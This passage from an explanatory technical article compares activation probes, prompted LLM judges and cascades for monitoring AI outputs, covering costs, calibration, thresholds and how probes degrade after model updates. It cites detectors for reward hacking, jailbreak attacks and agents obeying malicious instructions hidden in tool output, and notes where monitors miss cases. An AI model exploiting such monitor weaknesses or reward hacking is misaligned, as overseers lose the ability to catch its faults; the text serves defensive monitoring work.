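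Both companies' probes read the states of the model they protect. Using a separate observer model makes the first stage more expensive, and that stage can account for most of the total cost. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first stage was a separate classifier about a third as expensive as the second. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the first made up about 77% of the total.

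At the illustrative prices above, the insurer could run the 14B observer on every answer and send 8% to GPT-6 Astra for about $1.08 per 1,000 answers, an elevenfold saving over sending every answer to Astra. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the saving would be less than threefold. With Jev, the cascade would cost more than sending every answer to the judge.

### When a second opinion helps

A cascade can beat its stronger stage only if the first stage keeps some cases that it gets right and the stronger stage would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that this condition often fails. They compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50%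 of the time.

Cascades from Jev to these judges mainly saved money. They gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels.

Li, Miao and colleagues built a cascade that passed 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6 Astra as the second stage. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two harder sets of tasks, where Jev alone was 14 points behind GPT-6, the cascade had to pass on 74% of pairs to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. The saving therefore depends on how many cases the cheap stage can settle, which the insurer can find out only by testing it on its own answers.

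A prompted judge may share fewer mistakes with a probe than with a second prompted judge. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* experiments, the probe and the small classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe with a classifier also helped more than averaging two classifiers. But those classifiers were trained on the task. None of these studies pairs a frozen observer's probe with a zero-shot frontier judge, so it is unclear how much their errors overlap.

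### Averaging instead of routing

Running two detectors on everything and averaging their scores costs more than a cascade, but it uses both opinions on every case. Rathmayr and colleagues combined the Grounding Probe with LettuceDetect, the encoder that marks unsupported stretches of text:

score = 0.45 × encoder + 0.55 × probe

The blend uses the encoder's highest score for any token. With the 14B observer, it raised AUROC from the encoder's 0.864 to 0.924. The team chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. With the 3B observer, the blend still reached 0.915.

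Running the encoder and then the 14B observer would take about 280 milliseconds per answer. Running them at the same time on separate processors should take only as long as the slower one, 198 milliseconds. In a test, this took a third longer than predicted, perhaps because both stages had to share a host computer.

The team also tried routing, in which only uncertain answers went to the probe and its score replaced the first detector's. This raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over the encoder, at most about half the blend's gain, but lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, even at the best threshold.

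The problem was that the final list mixed scores on two scales. Answers settled at the first stage kept scores near zero, while the probe's scores spread across the middle of the range. If the first detector gives a missed fabrication 0.08 and the probe gives a sound answer 0.45, a threshold low enough to catch the fabrication also flags the sound answer. Averaging the two detectors' scores for every case puts all the results on one scale.

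The comparison is not exact, because the routing system's first stage also used word overlap and text embeddings. It also does not show that cascades fail in general. In Kramár and colleagues' system, the second stage returns a decision instead of a score, so the system never has to rank the second stage's output against the probe's.

### From a score to an alarm

Two detectors set to the same false-alarm rate raise about the same number of false alarms, even if one catches more hacks. In the headline figures for reward hacking, the trained detector caught 83% of hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 agent runs with 100 hacks, either would raise 495 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven or eight would be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking the false ones would take more than 80 hours.

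GPT-5.4 could shorten that list by checking the trained detector's 578 alarms. This would cost about $6 at Belenky and colleagues' rough rate of one cent per transcript, compared with $100 for checking all 10,000 runs. If the detector and GPT-5.4 made independent errors, GPT-5.4 would confirm 59 of the 83 hacks and 25 of the 495 false alarms. If their errors overlap, it would confirm more of both.

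The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If the probe's probability *p* is accurate, flagging an answer is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If checking an answer costs the insurer $5 and sending out a wrong deadline costs $95, the insurer should flag any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate when they chose thresholds, because attacks are rare in Gemini's traffic.

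This rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of answers scored 0.3 are unsupported. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed rates. For the Grounding Probe, it was 0.073 to 0.088 on the mixed test set, depending on the observer, but up to 0.121 on a single task. Blending the probe with LettuceDetect lowered the 14B observer's error from 0.073 to 0.037.

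As explained earlier, the Grounding Probe's scores tend to be too high where fewer than half of all answers are unsupported. They can be corrected using odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / training base odds)

Equal class weights make the training base odds 1, so a score of 0.73 means odds of 2.7 that the answer is unsupported. If only one answer in a hundred is unsupported, the base odds are 1/99. Multiplying 2.7 by 1/99 gives corrected odds of 0.027, which is a probability below 3%.

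The blend's F1 also fell, from 0.82 on the mixed test set to between 0.56 and 0.58 on the two generators whose answers were unsupported about 10% of the time. Some of this drop comes from the lower fault rate rather than poor calibration. For example, a detector that catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones has an F1 of 0.77 when 35% of answers are faulty, but 0.51 when 10% are.

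Judges must also produce usable probabilities, especially in a cascade that passes on uncertain verdicts. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on judges' own hidden states to estimate how likely each verdict was to be correct. The estimates were better calibrated than those from existing methods and needed about a tenth of the computation. They were too low on easier datasets, so a cascade would pass on more of those cases than necessary.

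### How many sound answers a threshold needs

A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers in one set may flag more in the next. Gao worked out how many harmless cases, here sound answers, are enough to guard against this. Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* sound answers. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all *m* scores fall below the level that 5% of sound answers exceed. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% at *m* = 59. Keeping the rate to at most 1% with the same 95% confidence takes 299 sound answers.

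These are minimum numbers, and they don't measure how many faults the threshold catches. The answers must also be independent, so ten versions of one answer count as one.

Gao applied thresholds of this kind to four datasets. On two of them, one about high-stakes inputs and one about whether a model would refuse a request, monitors that combined hidden states with text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, they caught only 64% and 72% of positives. The safety margin in the thresholds caused some of the misses, since the actual false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.4%.

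In the third test, monitors predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts triggered one. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. The study's main probe had a false-alarm rate of 18.7% at a threshold meant to give 10%. A text-only monitor had a rate of 20%, so the problem was not specific to hidden states. The most likely cause is that the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. The 38 positive cases were also fewer than the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

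The fourth set had only 23 independent harmless cases for choosing a threshold, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

False alarms add up over repeated checks just as they do over several probes. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag about 40% of honest conversations. If an alarm at any point sends the conversation to a reviewer, the insurer should set its threshold by the false-alarm rate per conversation, not per check.

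### Keeping the checker working

Updating a model can break a probe that reads its states. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and ran the same probes again.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
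|---|---|---|
| Storing weights with fewer bits | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | about −0.04 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | −0.06 | 54% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least. The information the probes relied on was usually still present but had moved within the hidden states. In a separate set of 111 failures, realigning the new model's hidden states with the old model's repaired every probe without new labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse requests degraded ordinary probes, and that the paper's distance-based method substantially reduced the damage.

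Duan found small losses from compression, but Rathmayr and colleagues saw larger drops when they mismatched precisions. The models, tasks and probes all differed, so the insurer should test any change in precision on its own answers.

An observer avoids most of this trouble because the insurer decides when to change it. The insurer can keep the same downloaded model for years, while a vendor may alter or withdraw a hosted judge. To switch to a better observer, the insurer has to fit new probes but can reuse its labels.

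Each new property needs its own labels and its own probe. The labels are far more expensive than the extra computation, which is small because one forward pass produces the states for every probe that uses the same input template. Ten probes would add less than five milliseconds to the observer's 60 to 198 milliseconds.

A prompted judge can start checking a new property the same day. If the regulator forbids promising customers a payment date, the insurer can add the rule to the judge's instruction. The insurer still needs some labelled answers to check the results and set a threshold, but about 100 may help a lot. When Li, Miao and colleagues used about that many to set their cascade's threshold cautiously, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5%.

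The judge can also point to the sentence that breaks the rule, which helps a reviewer decide quickly even if the judge's stated reason is not what produced its verdict. An insurer that uses a probe may therefore still want a judge to explain the alarms. The reviewers' decisions can then serve as labels for training the next probe, as long as the reviewers also check a random sample of answers that raised no alarm.
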